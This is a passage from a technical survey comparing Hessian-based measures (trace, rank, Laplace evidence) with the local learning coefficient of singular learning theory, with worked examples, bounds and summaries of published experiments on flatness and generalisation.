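The logarithms of the two volumes differ by a bounded amount. Dividing by log ε, which goes to minus infinity, makes this difference vanish in the limit, so both volumes have the same exponent λ. They must also have the same multiplicity m, since otherwise their ratio would contain a power of log 1/ε and could not stay bounded.

Lau and colleagues stress that their proof needs the limit, because the volume at any fixed tolerance changes with the parameterisation. Muta and Imaizumi suggest viewing the LLC as a new notion of flatness because, unlike measures built from Hessian eigenvalues, it does not depend on the parameterisation.

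Under a change of parameters, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, where J contains the derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. This preserves its rank but generally changes its trace. Away from a minimum, the gradient adds a term that can also change the rank.

### How much rescaling matters in practice

In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol replies that rescaling distorts the gradient just as badly, and that nobody gives up gradient descent because of it. Practitioners also keep one parameterisation throughout training. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) points out that weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, breaks the rescaling symmetry. On the curve of minima above, the penalty is proportional to a² + 1/a², which is smallest at a = 1, so weight decay favours the flattest point.

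These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary training produces wildly rescaled networks. They are less useful for comparing runs with different weight decay, or an early checkpoint with a late one, because the scale of the weights may differ.

One remedy is to measure each step relative to the size of the weight. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, multiply each entry H_ij by |w_i||w_j|, so the trace becomes Σ w_i²H_ii. In the two-parameter network this is a²/a² + a²/a² = 2 at every minimum. We can get this trace from the same Hessian-vector products as the ordinary one by multiplying each term v_i(Hv)_i by w_i² before summing. But the result still depends on steepness, and reparameterizations that mix the weights still change it.

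*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) instead divides every curvature by the trace, which keeps only the shape of the spectrum. Rescaling all parameters by the same factor doesn't change this shape, but rescaling layers by different factors still can. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by α = 2 and dividing another's by α changes their curvatures from 1 and 1 to 1/4 and 4.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance in parameter space with the Fisher matrix instead of ordinary distance, which makes sharpness independent of the parameterisation. Applied fully, this kind of correction removes steepness from the measure. Where the Hessian and the Fisher matrix agree, their ratio is 1 in every direction with curvature, so the trace of the ratio is the rank.

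### Equal traces, different learning coefficients

Rescaling is not the only problem. Even with fixed units, the same trace can come from one steep direction or from many gentle ones.

| Loss in two parameters | Trace at the minimum | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁², with w₂ free | 2 | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2 | 3/4 |
| ½(w₁² + w₂²) | 2 | 1 |
| ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² at (1, 1) | 2 | 1/2 |
| ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² at (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 1/2 |

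The trace and the learning coefficient λ can also rank minima in opposite orders. A minimum with one curved direction, of curvature 10, has a trace of 10 and λ = 1/2. A minimum with ten curved directions, each of curvature 0.1, has a trace of 1 and λ = 5. The second minimum is ten times flatter by the trace but ten times more complex by the learning coefficient. A rising trace during training may therefore mean that the loss constrains more directions, or only that it has become steeper along directions it already constrained.

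A few large curvatures can make up most of the trace. Suppose a network has ten curvatures of 100 and 10,000 curvatures of 0.01, with the loss constant in all other directions. The large ones add 1,000 to the trace and the small ones add 100. But λ is 5,005, and the small curvatures account for 5,000 of it. Removing half of the small curvatures would nearly halve λ but lower the trace by less than 5%, which is well within the error of a trace estimate from a modest number of probes.

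Quartic directions, such as w₂ in w₁² + w₂⁴, add to λ but not to the trace. Adding noise of variance σ² to the weights does raise the loss along w₂, by 3σ⁴ on average, but for σ = 0.1 this is 0.0003, compared with 0.01 from w₁. Measuring the loss under added noise is therefore little better than the trace at detecting such directions unless the noise is large.

### Confidence flattens the loss

Granziol's main argument against the trace concerns classifiers with a cross-entropy loss and doesn't involve rescaling between layers. Once such a network classifies its training data correctly, larger weights make it more confident and push the loss towards zero. At low loss, cross-entropy behaves like an exponential of the network's outputs. Its second derivatives are then a polynomial in the weights multiplied by this exponential, which shrinks faster than the polynomial grows.

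He illustrates this with a product of three weights. If all three equal u and the loss is exp(−u³), the trace is 3u⁴exp(−u³). The trace is about 1.1 at u = 1 and 0.016 at u = 2, although the model has the same three parameters and predicts the same class in both cases.

This example has no minimum at finite weights, so it does not allow a strict comparison with λ, but a one-weight logistic model does. Suppose the input is always 1 and the label is positive with probability q. The best weight is log(q/(1 − q)), and the curvature there is q(1 − q). When q rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the weight grows from 2.2 to 4.6 and the curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.0099. The trace shrinks by a factor of about nine as the model becomes more certain, but λ stays at 1/2.

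If this mechanism matters in practice, weight decay should make minima sharper, because it keeps the weights small. Granziol first tested this on logistic regression for handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters. As he raised the weight decay from 0 to 0.0001 and then 0.0005, the mean curvature rose from 0.0132 to 0.0153 and 0.0171, corresponding to traces of about 104, 120 and 134. Validation accuracy also rose, from 93.5% to 94.0% and 94.1%, so the minima with larger traces generalised slightly better.

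For deeper networks, positive and negative curvatures could cancel in the trace, so he reports the largest curvature and the Frobenius norm, which is based on squared curvatures. Training a wide residual network without weight decay made its largest curvature almost 30 times smaller but lowered its validation accuracy by more than five percentage points. This supports his claim that low curvature need not mean good generalisation. He did not estimate the LLC, so these experiments do not show how λ changed.

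### What the trace can add

The strongest defence of the trace is that it can carry information about the constant c in V(ε) ≈ cε^λ, which λ does not capture. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that this constant can distinguish minima with the same exponent. Near the point (a, 1/a) in the two-parameter network, the parameters with excess loss at most ε form a strip of width 2√(2ε/Tr(H)), which is about seven times narrower at a = 10 than at a = 1. This difference changes the free energy by an amount that does not grow with the sample size, but it can still determine which of two minima with the same loss and the same λ has the lower free energy.

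However, the trace is only a rough guide to c, because with several curvatures c depends on their product. Curvatures of 1 and 1 give the same low-loss area as curvatures of 100 and 0.01, although the second pair's trace is about fifty times larger. The constant also depends on the ball in which we measure the volume. Dinh and colleagues prove that, without a ball, the connected low-loss region around every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero.

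The trace is better suited to estimating how noise affects the loss. Rounding every weight to a grid of spacing Δ acts roughly like adding independent noise of variance Δ²/12, which raises the loss by about Δ²Tr(H)/24. For a spacing of 0.01, the increase is about 0.000008 when the trace is 2 and 0.0004 when it is 100. The trace's dependence on the units of the weights is appropriate here because the grid spacing is fixed in those units. The increase can't be calculated from λ alone.

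### Sharpness and generalisation

Most research on the trace examines whether it predicts generalisation, not whether it tracks λ. The results have been mixed. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), the correlation between average sharpness and generalisation for ResNet-18 image classifiers with normalised outputs ranged from 0.18 to −0.43 as the noise grew. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reviews later work that still finds a link between flatness and generalisation, including studies that use rescaling-invariant measures.

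Shoham and colleagues compared several measures on small networks trained on three image datasets, using the Fisher matrix computed from the training data in place of the Hessian. They compared each measure with the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.28 for the trace, 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue, and 0.84 for the effective number of parameters with the weight decay as its threshold. In this experiment, a soft count of directions tracked the gap much better than their total curvature did. But the networks also differed in architecture and amount of training data, which is a hard test for an uncorrected trace.

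Cheng and colleagues corrected the trace for weight size and paired it with a second measure, such as the norm of the weights. For pairs of networks in which one was lower on both measures, they counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. If the measures were unrelated to the gap, this would happen about half the time. They compared the ordinary trace with a finite-noise version, which is the average rise in loss divided by σ². The noise in this version is typically half the size of each weight.

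| Networks compared | Trace, with weight norm | Finite noise, with weight norm | Trace, with output norm | Finite noise, with output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
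| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Combined with the weight norm, the trace worked well for the standard ResNet18 but was no better than chance for the same network without batch normalisation. Using large noise fixed most of the failures within a single architecture, though WideResNet without batch normalisation remained a problem. Noise of this size can reach well beyond the region where the quadratic approximation holds, so its success is not evidence for Hessian-based measures. Replacing the trace with the largest eigenvalue usually made much less difference than changing the size of the noise.

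The output norm measures how large the network's outputs are on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting the average over the classes. Using it fixed the ordinary trace's failures in most cases, which fits Granziol's point that confidence distorts curvature. But the results with the output norm hardly depended on which sharpness measure was used, so the output norm itself probably accounts for much of the improvement.

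### When two traces are comparable

A trace comparison is fair when the networks have the same architecture, parameterisation, loss and data, and similar weight norms. Classifiers should also have outputs of similar size, because correcting for weight size does not remove the effect of confidence. Under these conditions, a larger trace means a sharper minimum. It means a larger λ only if the typical curvature of the constrained directions is the same and the degenerate directions contribute nothing to λ.

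Checkpoints from one run meet the first two conditions automatically, but their weights and confidence usually change during training, so it helps to plot the weight norm and output norm beside the trace. If the trace falls while the outputs grow, greater confidence may fully explain the fall, which is then weak evidence that the network has become simpler.

Batch normalisation layers also need to stay in the same mode throughout. They normalise with the current batch's statistics in training mode and with stored averages in evaluation mode. When Granziol switched his wide residual networks to evaluation mode, the gap in largest curvature between the runs with and without weight decay grew from almost 30-fold to nearly 1,000-fold.

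## Hessian rank: a lower bound and a loose upper bound

Unlike the trace, the rank ignores how steep the curved directions are. Half the rank equals λ at minimally singular minima, and at all other minima it still limits how small and how large λ can be. If a network has d parameters and its Hessian at a minimum w* has rank r, then

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

Muta and Imaizumi rigorously prove the lower bound, which others had sketched. The upper bound comes from a forum post by Bushnaq (2024), *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*. He could not find this bound in the literature, and Murfet had not heard of it either.

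### The splitting lemma and the lower bound

The proof of the lower bound rests on the splitting lemma. Near a minimum there are smooth new coordinates (u, v), with r entries in u and d − r entries in v, in which the loss is

L = L(w*) + u₁² + … + u_r² + R(v).

The remainder R is never negative, and its value and its first and second derivatives are zero at the minimum. If the minimum is minimally singular, R is zero everywhere near it.

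The construction of these coordinates starts from the principal directions of the Hessian, with u the coordinates along the r curved directions and v the coordinates along the rest. For each fixed v near the minimum, the loss has a lowest point σ(v) in the u directions, because it curves upwards there. Measuring u from σ(v) removes the linear term in u, so at fixed v the loss is its lowest value plus a positive quadratic form in u. The coefficients of this form may vary with u and v, but a further change of coordinates turns it into a plain sum of squares. The remaining term is R(v) = L(σ(v), v) − L(w*), which cannot be negative because w* is a minimum.

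Since R is never negative, a point can have excess loss below ε only if u₁² + … + u_r² is below ε. This confines u to the same small ball as at a minimally singular minimum, so V(ε) is at most a constant times ε^(r/2), and λ is at least r/2. Higher-order terms can shrink the low-loss region further, but they cannot loosen this restriction on u.

The change of coordinates matters because how the loss rises along a straight degenerate direction does not determine what that direction contributes to λ. For example, w₁² + w₂⁴ and (w₁ − w₂²)² both have curvatures 2 and 0 at the origin, and both equal w₂⁴ along the w₂ axis. Yet λ is 3/4 for the first loss and 1/2 for the second, because the coordinate u = w₁ − w₂² turns the second into u² and leaves R = 0. The minima of the second loss form the parabola w₁ = w₂².

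### Bushnaq's upper bound

The upper bound starts from the fact that Z(n), the integral of exp(−nK) for the excess loss K, shrinks like n^(−λ), apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Bushnaq adapts the proof in Watanabe's textbook that λ never exceeds d/2. He again lets u hold the r curved principal directions and v the d − r degenerate ones, this time without bending the coordinates, and keeps only a small box around the minimum:

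|u_i| ≤ n^(−1/2) and |v_j| ≤ n^(−1/4).

The integrand is positive, so discarding everything outside the box can only make the integral smaller. Inside the box, u and v² are at most of order n^(−1/2), so the terms in u², uv² and v⁴ in the Taylor expansion of K are at most of order n^(−1). All the other terms are smaller. So nK stays below some constant C throughout the box, and Z(n) is at least exp(−C) times the volume of the box, which is proportional to n^(−(r/2 + (d − r)/4)). Therefore λ is at most r/2 + (d − r)/4, because a larger λ would make Z(n) eventually fall below this lower bound.

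The argument requires that the loss have no cubic term in v alone. It has none, because such a term would change sign between v and −v, and the loss would drop below its minimum on one side. The first version of the post did not use this fact. It allowed for a cubic term, so the sides of the box in the v directions had to shrink to n^(−1/3), which gave (d − r)/3 instead of (d − r)/4. Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out the improvement, and Bushnaq corrected the post in August 2024.

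The proof assumes that w* is a true minimum of the population loss, that the loss is smooth enough for a fourth-order expansion, and that the prior is positive around w*. The post has not been peer-reviewed, but the splitting lemma provides an independent check. The remainder R(v) is at most a constant times ‖v‖⁴, so the low-loss region contains a set of volume proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d − r)/4).

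Some models reach the upper bound. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, derives the exact value

λ = ½ (r + (d − r)/m)

for a class of models in which the degenerate parameters first affect the log-likelihood at order m. Here m is a different number from the multiplicity. The formula also requires that the order-m effect is non-zero in every degenerate direction and that changes in the other parameters cannot cancel it. The loss then rises as the power 2m of the distance, and m = 2 gives exactly Bushnaq's bound. For larger m, each degenerate direction contributes less.

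One of Kurumadani's examples has m = 2. Someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. The coins land heads with probability ½ + θ₁ − θ₂ and ½ + θ₂, and both are actually fair. Changing θ₁ shifts the average number of heads, which is a first-order change in the distribution of the counts. Changing θ₂ raises one coin's probability of heads and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the average does not change and only the spread of the counts increases, by an amount proportional to θ₂². The excess loss is θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ to leading order. With d = 2 and r = 1, both the formula and the upper bound give λ = 3/4.

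### How much the rank alone can settle

The upper bound simplifies to (d + r)/4. For a network with d = 1,000,000 parameters and Hessian rank r = 10,000, λ lies between 5,000 and 252,500. The upper bound is about fifty times the lower bound, and the Hessian at that point cannot narrow the range further.

Comparing two minima of the same network is just as hard. If their ranks are r_A and r_B, the bounds guarantee that B has the larger λ only when r_B/2 > (d + r_A)/4, that is, when r_B > (d + r_A)/2. With d = 1,000,000 and r_A = 10,000, r_B would have to exceed 505,000. The bounds therefore allow λ to fall even when the rank rises from 10,000 to 100,000.

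Bushnaq is more optimistic. He argues that the Hessian's spectrum can give a good idea of λ when few curvatures vanish, in reply to the frequent warning in introductions to singular learning theory that the Hessian does not suffice to measure a basin's volume. The bounds support his claim. With d = 1,000,000 and r = 950,000, λ lies between 475,000 and 487,500, an interval less than 3% wide. Whether this helps in practice depends on how many curvatures of a trained network are exactly zero, which is awkward to determine.

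### Equal λ at different ranks

Reduced-rank regression is a good test of the bounds because its learning coefficients are known exactly. The model is a linear network with a narrow hidden layer. It multiplies its input x by a matrix V and then by a matrix U. Muta and Imaizumi use 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, so the model has d = 2 × (3 + 10) = 26 parameters. The target copies the first input to the first output and sets the other outputs to zero. This needs only one hidden unit, so the other is redundant.

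The comparison is between three minima that all compute the target exactly. In each, the first hidden unit does the copying, and the minima differ in what keeps the second unit from affecting the output.

| Weights of the second hidden unit | λ | Rank r | r/2 | (d + r)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming zero, outgoing non-zero | 7 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Outgoing zero, incoming non-zero | 10.5 | 21 | 10.5 | 11.75 |
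| Both zero | 7 | 12 | 6 | 9.5 |

The loss is the sum of squared errors over the 10 × 3 = 30 entries of UV, so the Hessian's rank at each minimum is the number of independent first-order changes in UV that small weight changes can produce. Small changes dU and dV change UV by dU·V + U·dV to first order. This sum can equal any change except one that connects an input direction that V maps to zero with an output direction outside the range of U. At the first minimum, V maps two input directions to zero and eight output directions are outside the range of U, so the rank is 30 − 2 × 8 = 14. The same count gives 30 − 1 × 9 = 21 for the second minimum and 30 − 2 × 9 = 12 for the third.

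Half the Hessian rank equals λ at the first two minima. At the third it is 6, while λ is 7 and the upper bound is 9.5. The difference of 1 between half the rank and λ comes from the second hidden unit. In suitable coordinates, the loss there is a sum of twelve squares plus the term |a|²|b|², where a holds the unit's two incoming weights from the ignored inputs and b holds its nine outgoing weights to the unreached outputs. Three further directions are completely flat. The extra term is fourth-order, so it adds nothing to the Hessian. It is small whenever a is short, whatever the value of b. Since a has two entries, the volume where |a| is below about ε^(1/2) is proportional to (ε^(1/2))² = ε, so the term adds 1 to λ. The term is also small when b is short, but this constrains nine weights, so the corresponding volume shrinks much faster and does not affect the exponent.

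The first and third minima therefore have the same λ, although their ranks differ by two. At the third minimum, giving the second hidden unit outgoing weights of length δ leaves the network's output unchanged, because the unit still receives no input. The loss then has curvature of about 2δ² in each of the unit's two incoming weights from the ignored inputs, so the rank rises from 12 to 14, matching the first minimum, however small δ is. The rank is a property of a single point, whereas λ depends on the volume of the whole neighbourhood, which already includes the points with δ above zero.

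This suggests using nearby minima to get a better upper bound. Every ball around a minimum w* contains smaller balls around the equally good minima close to it, so λ at w* cannot exceed λ at minima arbitrarily near it. The third minimum has neighbours of the first kind, where λ equals half the Hessian rank, so its λ is at most 7. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) uses the same idea to bound a model's overall learning coefficient, and recommends looking for better points to tighten the bound. In a trained network, this would mean moving along the set of minima and measuring the rank at several points. It would also require some assurance that the chosen points are minimally singular.

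Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gets a sharper bound for networks with one hidden layer by also counting the weights on redundant units. The paper compares the rule to shopping on a budget. The budget is the number of incoming weights on redundant units, and the number of outgoing weights limits how many items the shopper may buy. An item's price is the order at which it enters the expansion of the unit's activation function. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, and 2λ is at most r plus the number of items bought, fractions included. If we set aside the input and the output that the target uses, the budget at the third minimum is 2, the limit is 9 items, and every item costs 1. The shopper buys 2 items, so 2λ is at most 12 + 2 = 14, which is the exact value.

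The gain is larger for a nonlinear network. For example, a network with one input, one output, ten hidden tanh units, a target of zero and all twenty weights at zero has a Hessian of zero, so the rank places λ only between 0 and 5. The expansion of tanh contains only odd powers, so the items have sizes 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, with one item of each size. A capacity of 10 holds the first three, which take up 9, and one seventh of the fourth, which gives λ ≤ 11/7, or about 1.57. Kurumadani reports that for networks with a single input, his rule agrees with the exact values from earlier work. With several inputs, the bound can be too high. Applying the rule also requires knowing which units are redundant, which is seldom obvious in a trained network.

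Muta and Imaizumi also calculate the learning coefficient for a linear network with three weight matrices, 5 inputs, hidden widths of 3 and 2, one output and a target of zero. They set one matrix to zero and give the others full rank. The coefficient is 1 when the zero matrix is the last one, 1.5 when it is the middle one and 2.5 when it is the first. (The paper prints 1/2 for the last-matrix case, but its own formula gives 1.) The loss at these points is equivalent to a sum of 2, 3 and 5 squares respectively, so half the Hessian rank equals the learning coefficient at all three.

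### A generalisation bound where the rank does better

Muta and Imaizumi prove the lower bound on λ in order to connect λ with generalisation. Their route goes through the covering number, which is the number of reference functions needed so that every network in a neighbourhood has a loss within τ of one of them. If a few functions suffice, the training loss is a reliable guide to the test loss across the whole neighbourhood. Around a parameter that fits the true function perfectly, they show that the covering number is at most

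(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ), for every τ above a floor ρ.

Here L measures how quickly the loss changes along the curved directions, and ρ grows with the square of the neighbourhood's radius δ.

The proof of this result first obtains the bound with the Hessian rank r as the exponent, then replaces r with 2λ, which is at least as large. The rank therefore gives the sharper bound. At the third minimum of the reduced-rank example, the exponent is 12 with the rank and 14 with twice the learning coefficient.

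With high probability, the test loss therefore exceeds the training loss by at most 96√(2λLB/n), plus a term proportional to δ² and a small allowance. B is the largest value the loss takes in the neighbourhood. Even with L = B = 1 and 2λ = 14, the main term is 0.36 for a million samples, and the δ² term does not shrink as n grows. The bound supports the idea that a smaller λ goes with better generalisation, but it is too loose to predict the test loss of a real network.

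### Rank formulas for linear networks

For deep linear networks, the rank follows from the architecture alone. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, assume that every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, which random initialisation practically guarantees. They prove that the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian then has rank

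q(s + K − q),

where s is the number of independent input directions, K is the number of outputs, and q is the smallest of s, K and the hidden widths. For the whole Hessian, whose second part vanishes at a perfect fit, they prove an upper bound, and in their experiments the rank was always 2qM − Tq² + q(s + K), with M hidden units in all and T weight matrices.

For example, a network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, and 10 outputs has 2,720 weights, and q is 10. At initialisation the Hessian rank is 1,440, just over half the number of weights. If training reaches a perfect fit with the weight matrices still at full rank, the Hessian rank is 640. The bounds then put λ between 320 and 840. The true value is 320, because the Hessian rank stays constant around such a point and the minimum is minimally singular.

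A falling Hessian rank early in training is not evidence that λ is falling. In this example, the rank falls from 1,440 to 640 only because the errors shrink, which removes the second part of the Hessian. The bounds on λ do not apply at the start of training, when the network is not at a minimum and some of the curvatures counted in the rank are negative.

The formula also fails when the network has more capacity than the target needs. For the reduced-rank network it gives 2 × (3 + 10 − 2) = 22. No exact fit can have this Hessian rank, because the product of two full-rank matrices would have rank 2 and the target has rank 1. Half of 22 is 11, which exceeds λ at all three minima in the table, so the lower bound is guaranteed only when the rank is measured at the minimum rather than computed from the architecture.

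### Counting curvatures that are almost zero

Nonlinear networks rarely have a clear division between zero and non-zero curvatures. Singh and colleagues computed complete Hessians in 64-bit precision for small networks on image data, so that approximation would not distort the count. In a tanh network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, many curvatures that would be exactly zero in a linear network were tiny but positive. Counting every curvature above machine precision inflated the rank, so they used the numerical rank, which counts only curvatures above a chosen threshold.

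With a suitable threshold, the formulas for linear networks predicted the numerical rank well. For a ReLU network with the same hidden widths, Singh and colleagues rebuilt the Hessian from only its largest curvatures, keeping as many as the linear formula gives, and the error was 0.002%. The discarded curvatures therefore hardly matter for reproducing the matrix, but they could still matter for λ, because every positive curvature, however small, adds one half to it.

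Raising the threshold can only lower the numerical rank, so half the numerical rank is still a valid lower bound on λ as long as the counted curvatures are real and the point is a minimum. The upper bound can fail because it adds only one quarter for each uncounted direction, while an uncounted direction with a tiny positive curvature contributes one half. For example, if a loss has 100 parameters, all with curvature 0.000001, then λ is 50. With a threshold of 0.001, the numerical rank is zero and the formula for the upper bound gives 25.

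The two ways of counting can give very different ranks for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Singh and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the inputs, the Hessian at a minimum has at least one zero eigenvalue for each active hidden unit. A network with 64 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 7,400 weights, so the Hessian's rank is at most 7,300. If the rank reaches this limit and the loss is smooth enough near the minimum, λ lies between 3,650 and 3,675. The linear formula, used to estimate the numerical rank at a perfect fit, gives only 640. Putting 640 into the same bounds gives a range from 320 to 2,010, which does not overlap with the first.

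This limits Bushnaq's case for the rank. When few curvatures are exactly zero, the bounds on λ are close together, but the rank may include thousands of curvatures that affect the volume only at extremely small loss tolerances. An LLC estimate made at an ordinary sample size gives these curvatures little weight and may be far lower than λ. Bushnaq suggests treating a curvature as zero when it is too small to matter at the chosen noise scale. This is a sensible way to approximate the estimate, as is a soft count such as N_eff, but the proof of the upper bound covers only exact zeros.

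Muta and Imaizumi tested the lower bound on nonlinear networks by comparing the ordered curvatures with twice the LLC estimate. The networks had three inputs and one output, with either one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. For each network, they built five parameter settings that made its output zero everywhere. In the last hidden layer, some units had no incoming weights and the rest had no outgoing weights, and the five settings differed in the number of each kind.

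With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large curvatures, with some fluctuation. The curvatures declined gradually, so the exact rank was hard to determine. The result is encouraging but does not fully test the theorem, which concerns the exact rank and the exact λ. A sampled estimate can miss small curvatures, and deciding which curvatures count as large is partly a matter of judgement.

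The ReLU results did not clearly support the bound. The theorem requires an analytic loss, and ReLU has a kink at zero. The chosen settings make this worse, because a unit whose incoming weights are all zero is at the kink for every input. The output then has no derivative with respect to those weights, and the value software returns for it is a convention. Trained ReLU networks seldom have units exactly at the kink, so the failure may be less severe for them, but these experiments do not test this.

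Muta and Imaizumi propose using the bound in the other direction, with twice the LLC estimate as a guide to how many curvatures to keep. This could help someone who needs a low-rank approximation of the Hessian and has already run the sampler, but not someone who wants the rank in order to avoid sampling. Without the sampler, they have to fix the threshold in advance, use it for every checkpoint, and check that the comparison does not change when the threshold changes by a factor of ten.

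## Laplace evidence: the wrong coefficient on log n

The Laplace approximation uses all the curvatures to estimate the free energy, where λ is the coefficient of log n. The approximation gives d/2 for this coefficient, which is correct for regular models but usually too large for neural networks. The standard fix is to add a prior term to the Hessian. This lowers the coefficient to r/2, which can be too small.

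### From a Gaussian integral to (d/2) log n

With a prior density φ, the free energy is −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w))φ(w) dw. The Laplace approximation makes two replacements near the minimum w*. It replaces nL_n(w) with nL_n(w*) + ½n Σ h_i v_i², and the prior with its value at w*. The integral then splits into d separate Gaussian integrals, one for each principal direction:

∫ exp(−½ n h_i v_i²) dv_i = √(2π/(n h_i)).

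Minus the logarithm of this is ½ log n + ½ log h_i − ½ log 2π. Adding up the directions gives

F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(w*),

where log det H is the sum of the log h_i. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) keeps only the first two terms, because the others do not grow with n.

The derivation requires a positive-definite Hessian for two reasons. First, the Gaussian integral is finite only if every h_i is positive. Second, positive curvature confines the posterior to distances of about (n h_i)^(−1/2) from w*, where the higher-order terms become negligible as n grows and can be dropped. Along a direction with h_i = 0, only the dropped terms can confine the posterior.

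*SunBURST* (2026), a method for computing Laplace evidence on GPUs, states that the Laplace formula requires a smooth loss with a unique minimum and a positive-definite Hessian there. The relative error of the integral then shrinks like 1/n, and the formula is exact when the posterior is Gaussian. If there are several minima, the method adds their contributions, which is accurate as long as the Gaussians around them barely overlap.

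### What a zero curvature does to the formula

A single redundant parameter makes the full formula diverge. If one h_i is zero, log det H is minus infinity, and so is the estimated free energy. The model then appears to have infinite evidence, regardless of its other parameters.

The determinant makes a redundant model look infinitely good. BIC avoids this by dropping the determinant, but it still penalizes every parameter, so the model looks far too complex. For example, the linear network from the discussion of rank has 2,720 weights and λ = 320 at a perfect fit. With 60,000 samples, BIC's penalty is about 15,000, while λ log n is about 3,500.

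The Laplace approximation also has no log log n term. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses the loss a²b² on a square as an example. Here λ = 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2, so the complexity terms of the free energy are ½ log n − log log n. At a million samples this is 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3. BIC's penalty is 13.8, and replacing d/2 with the correct λ would reduce it only to 6.9.

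### Two regions with the same loss

Lau and colleagues use a two-parameter example to show how the wrong coefficient can lead to the wrong choice between regions. The excess loss is

K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴,

which is zero along the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. Near the line, K is (w₁ − 1)² times a positive factor, so the line is minimally singular and λ = 1/2. Near the origin, K is close to the eighth power of the distance from it. The points with K below ε form a disc of radius about ε^(1/8) and area about πε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

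A naive use of Laplace counts the parameters that each set of minima fixes and adds one half to the coefficient on log n for each. This gives 1/2 for the line, which fixes only w₁, and 1 for the origin, an isolated point that fixes both parameters.

| Quantity | Line w₁ = 1 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Naive dimension count | 1/2 | 1 |
| Half the Hessian rank, r/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With a million samples, the naive penalty is 6.9 for the line and 13.8 for the origin. If we ignore constants, this makes the line 1,000 times as probable as the origin.

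The integral of exp(−nK) gives the opposite result. With a flat prior, the neighbourhood of the origin contributes about 2.85n^(−1/4). The line contributes about 2.78n^(−1/2), which we get by integrating a Gaussian across the line at each value of w₂ and then integrating along the line. At a million samples, the origin therefore has about 32 times as much posterior mass as the whole line, or 97% of the total. This ratio grows like n^(1/4), so the naive answer gets worse with more data.

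The full formula with the determinant can't be used to rank the regions. The Hessian is singular in both, so the estimated free energy of each is minus infinity.

### Adding the prior precision to the Hessian

In practice, people who use Laplace evidence keep the determinant finite by including the prior. Suppose the prior is Gaussian, centred at zero, with precision α (one over the variance) for each parameter. The second derivatives of the negative log posterior are then those of nH + αI, where I is the identity matrix. The factors of 2π cancel, and the estimate becomes

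F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + ½α‖w*‖² + ½ Σ log(1 + n h_i/α).

The last sum is the damped log-determinant. A direction with zero curvature adds log 1 = 0 to it, so redundant parameters no longer cause an infinity. The growth rate of this penalty with respect to log n is

½ Σ n h_i/(n h_i + α).

As n grows, each term in the sum with h_i > 0 tends to 1, while terms with h_i = 0 remain zero, so the rate tends to r/2. At finite n, the rate is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with threshold c = α/n. At a minimum of the loss, r/2 is never greater than λ, so the repaired coefficient is either correct or too small.

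The comparison below uses four one-parameter losses, a million samples and α = 1. The exact penalties come from integrating exp(−nK) against the prior.

| Excess loss K | Exact penalty | Damped log-determinant | BIC, ½ log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 7.25 | 7.25 | 6.91 |
| 0.0001w² + w⁴ | 3.81 | 2.65 | 6.91 |
| w⁴ | 3.78 | 0 | 6.91 |
| constant | 0 | 0 | 6.91 |

For w⁴, the exact penalty grows as ¼ log n, which accounts for 3.45 of the 3.78 at n = 1 million. BIC overstates the penalty by a factor of almost two, and the repaired formula misses it completely. The second loss has positive curvature, so the conditions for the Laplace approximation hold in the limit. But the quadratic term dominates only at sample sizes well above 100 million, and at 1 million the approximation is off by more than 1.

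The repaired formula correctly ranks the origin above the other region in the two-region example, but it overstates the gap. It assigns the origin no penalty, so the difference between the penalties grows as ½ log n instead of ¼ log n.

In other cases the repaired formula ranks the wrong region first. Suppose two regions of a 100-parameter model have the same loss. In region A the loss is quartic in all 100 directions, so λ = 25. In region B it is quadratic in 40 directions and constant in the other 60, so λ = 20. With a million samples, λ log n is 345 for A and 276 for B, so B should rank well ahead of A. The repaired formula gives A a penalty of zero and B a penalty of at least 276, so it ranks A first. BIC gives both a penalty of 691, so it ranks them equally.

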